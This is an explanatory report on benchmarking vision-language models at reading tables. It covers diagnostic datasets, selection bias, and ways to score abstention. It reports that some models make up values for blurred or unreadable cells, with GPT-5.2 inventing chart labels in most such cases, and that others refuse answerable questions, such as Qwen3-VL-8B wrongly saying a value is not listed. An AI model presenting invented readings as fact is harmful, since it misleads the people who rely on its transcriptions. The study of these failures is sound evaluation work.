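The "about 79%" follows from the other scores in its row. Perception questions are mostly lookups, reasoning questions involve comparisons or simple arithmetic, and analysis questions take several steps.

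The researchers report a gain of 12.3 points for the two-stage method. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 5.7 of those, which leaves 6.6 for the separate search step. On the analysis questions, the two-stage model did slightly worse than the model with ordinary fine-tuning, by about five questions. These questions need an average of about 11 marked regions each, and the researchers suggest that errors in finding them build up.

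Better searching may explain only part of the two-stage model's 6.6-point lead over the ordinary model. The researchers measured how well the predicted boxes overlapped the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. As training raised the median overlap from 0.20 to 0.67, accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 71.6%. The two-stage model was already 4 points ahead when its boxes were very inaccurate, so some of its lead probably comes from something else, such as the explanations it learned to write before giving coordinates.

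Supplying the correct coordinates works much like the cropping control, but it leaves the whole table visible. It also identifies the cells the question depends on, so some of the 20.7-point gain over the untrained model comes from help with understanding the question. All the images were clean, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would find cells in a blurred or skewed table.

### TableParseMap

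TableParseMap, released in August 2026, is the collection of 916 real table images that Xiao and colleagues tagged by main problem. The tags cover five hard scenarios and nine types of error:

| Group | Tags and number of images |
|---|---|
| Hard scenarios (278) | Degraded images 66, very similar rows or columns 57, missing borders 52, irregular layouts 52, large tables 51 |
| Structural errors (307) | Merged cells 105, misalignment 54, omission 52, unsupported extra content 50, repetition 46 |
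| Text errors (331) | Formulas 154, special symbols 87, line breaks 54, plain text 36 |

When an image caused both structural and text errors, the annotators chose the structural tag. This makes sense if a missing cell also removes its text, but it means testers can't use the tags to measure how often models misread characters. Only the 36 plain-text images are specifically about ordinary words and numbers. The tags also describe errors the researchers saw while building the set, and a new model may fail differently on the same image. Testers can use the nine error types as a checklist, but they should label each model's output and allow more than one label.

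The researchers found the errors by running four models: MinerU2.5-Pro, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, GLM-OCR and Qwen3.5-397B. This puts those four at a disadvantage against models that weren't used to choose the images. On the 46 repetition images, Qwen3.5-397B has a TEDS of 35.5, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, which wasn't one of the four, has 83.2. The researchers probably chose many of these images because the larger model had repeated itself on them.

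Those 46 images change the ranking. Over the whole set, Qwen3.5-397B scores 80.8, behind Qwen3.5-35B (81.2) and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (81.9). Without them it would score 83.2, ahead of both. Xiao and colleagues say the set is for diagnosis and doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary tables. MinerU2.5-Pro came first among the models tested without DEC, despite being one of the four. Several of the researchers also worked on that model.

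### Invented values

A model that can't read a cell may give a plausible value instead, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B did with the blurred revenue table in WildStruct. One way to detect this is to cover the cell completely and ask again. If the model gives the same value, it probably didn't get that value from the cell. It may have memorized the value or worked it out from the rest of the table.

Another method is to make the correct text unlikely. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) changed about 5% of the characters in English, Chinese and Korean texts and counted the altered text as the correct transcription. A model that restores the original characters is relying on learned text patterns. In a table, the tester could change one number so that the column no longer adds up to its printed total. A model that transcribes the number that fits the total is calculating it instead of reading it.

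Vision-language models seem more prone to this than older text-recognition software. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five open models with two traditional systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system did. The effect may be smaller in tables, because numbers follow fewer patterns than words.

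Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, directly tested whether models invent answers when they can't read part of a chart. They blurred a single label or value in charts from scientific papers and asked eight models about it. Some of the blurred items were impossible to recover, while others could be inferred, for example from the scale of an axis. GPT-4o judged the replies.

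When the item could not be recovered, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, although a figure caption gives 90%. No other model exceeded 19%. GPT-5.2 (2025) expressed uncertainty in 8% of cases and made up an answer in 96%, so it sometimes did both. In one chart, the blurred label was "Academic Funding" and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Yet the two models scored almost the same on describing undamaged charts, at 90.2 and 91.6 out of 100.

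Direct questions may lead some models to invent answers. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable item 23% of the time when describing the whole chart, which was more often than when asked about the item directly. Gemini mentioned it more often under direct questioning (71%) than in descriptions (59%).

For inferable items, 66% of Gemini's guesses and 59% of GPT-5.2's were correct. For unrecoverable items, only 5% to 14% of the models' guesses were. Tables have inferable cells too, since a reader can work out one smudged figure from a total and the other figures. A test should accept such an answer and ideally have the model mark it as inferred.

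### Scoring abstention

KIE-HVQA, the benchmark of damaged cards, receipts and invoices by He and colleagues, scores abstention character by character. If the "e" in "Beautiful" is smudged but recognizable and the "t" and "i" are covered, the model should write "Beau", two spaces and "ful". For each answer, the similarity to the reference is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

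The researchers calculate this separately for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text, then average the three. These are the results on 400 test items, in percent:

| Model | Clear | Unclear | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
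| He and colleagues' 7B model, fine-tuned | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude scored lower on the clear characters than on the unclear ones, which suggests that the scores measure more than reading. The task also requires sorting the characters into groups, which the 7B model had been trained to do, so much of its 28-point lead over GPT-4o may come from familiarity with the task. The paper also lists identical scores for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

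For numbers, a visible placeholder is safer than a space. If a model can't read the 8 in 1820 and writes "1 20", software that later removes the space will turn it into 120. Writing "1?20" prevents this.

No benchmark seems to measure abstention specifically on blurred or noisy tables. TUBench comes closest, but it blanks out cells completely. A tester can build a small test from images whose evidence neither human reader could make out, and report two rates:

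invention rate = values given for unreadable evidence / questions with unreadable evidence

needless refusal rate = refusals on readable images / questions with readable evidence

Both are necessary because a model that always refuses has an invention rate of zero. Needless refusals can come from poor searching as well as caution. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-VL-8B missed the Discovery Channel row and concluded that the value wasn't listed, although the table contained both figures needed for the answer (246 − 183 = 63).

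To combine the two rates into one score, the tester has to decide how costly a wrong number is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 4 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. That might suit a company that copies figures into its accounts, while someone searching old price lists could set c much lower. The prompt should state the penalty, because the model can't take it into account otherwise.
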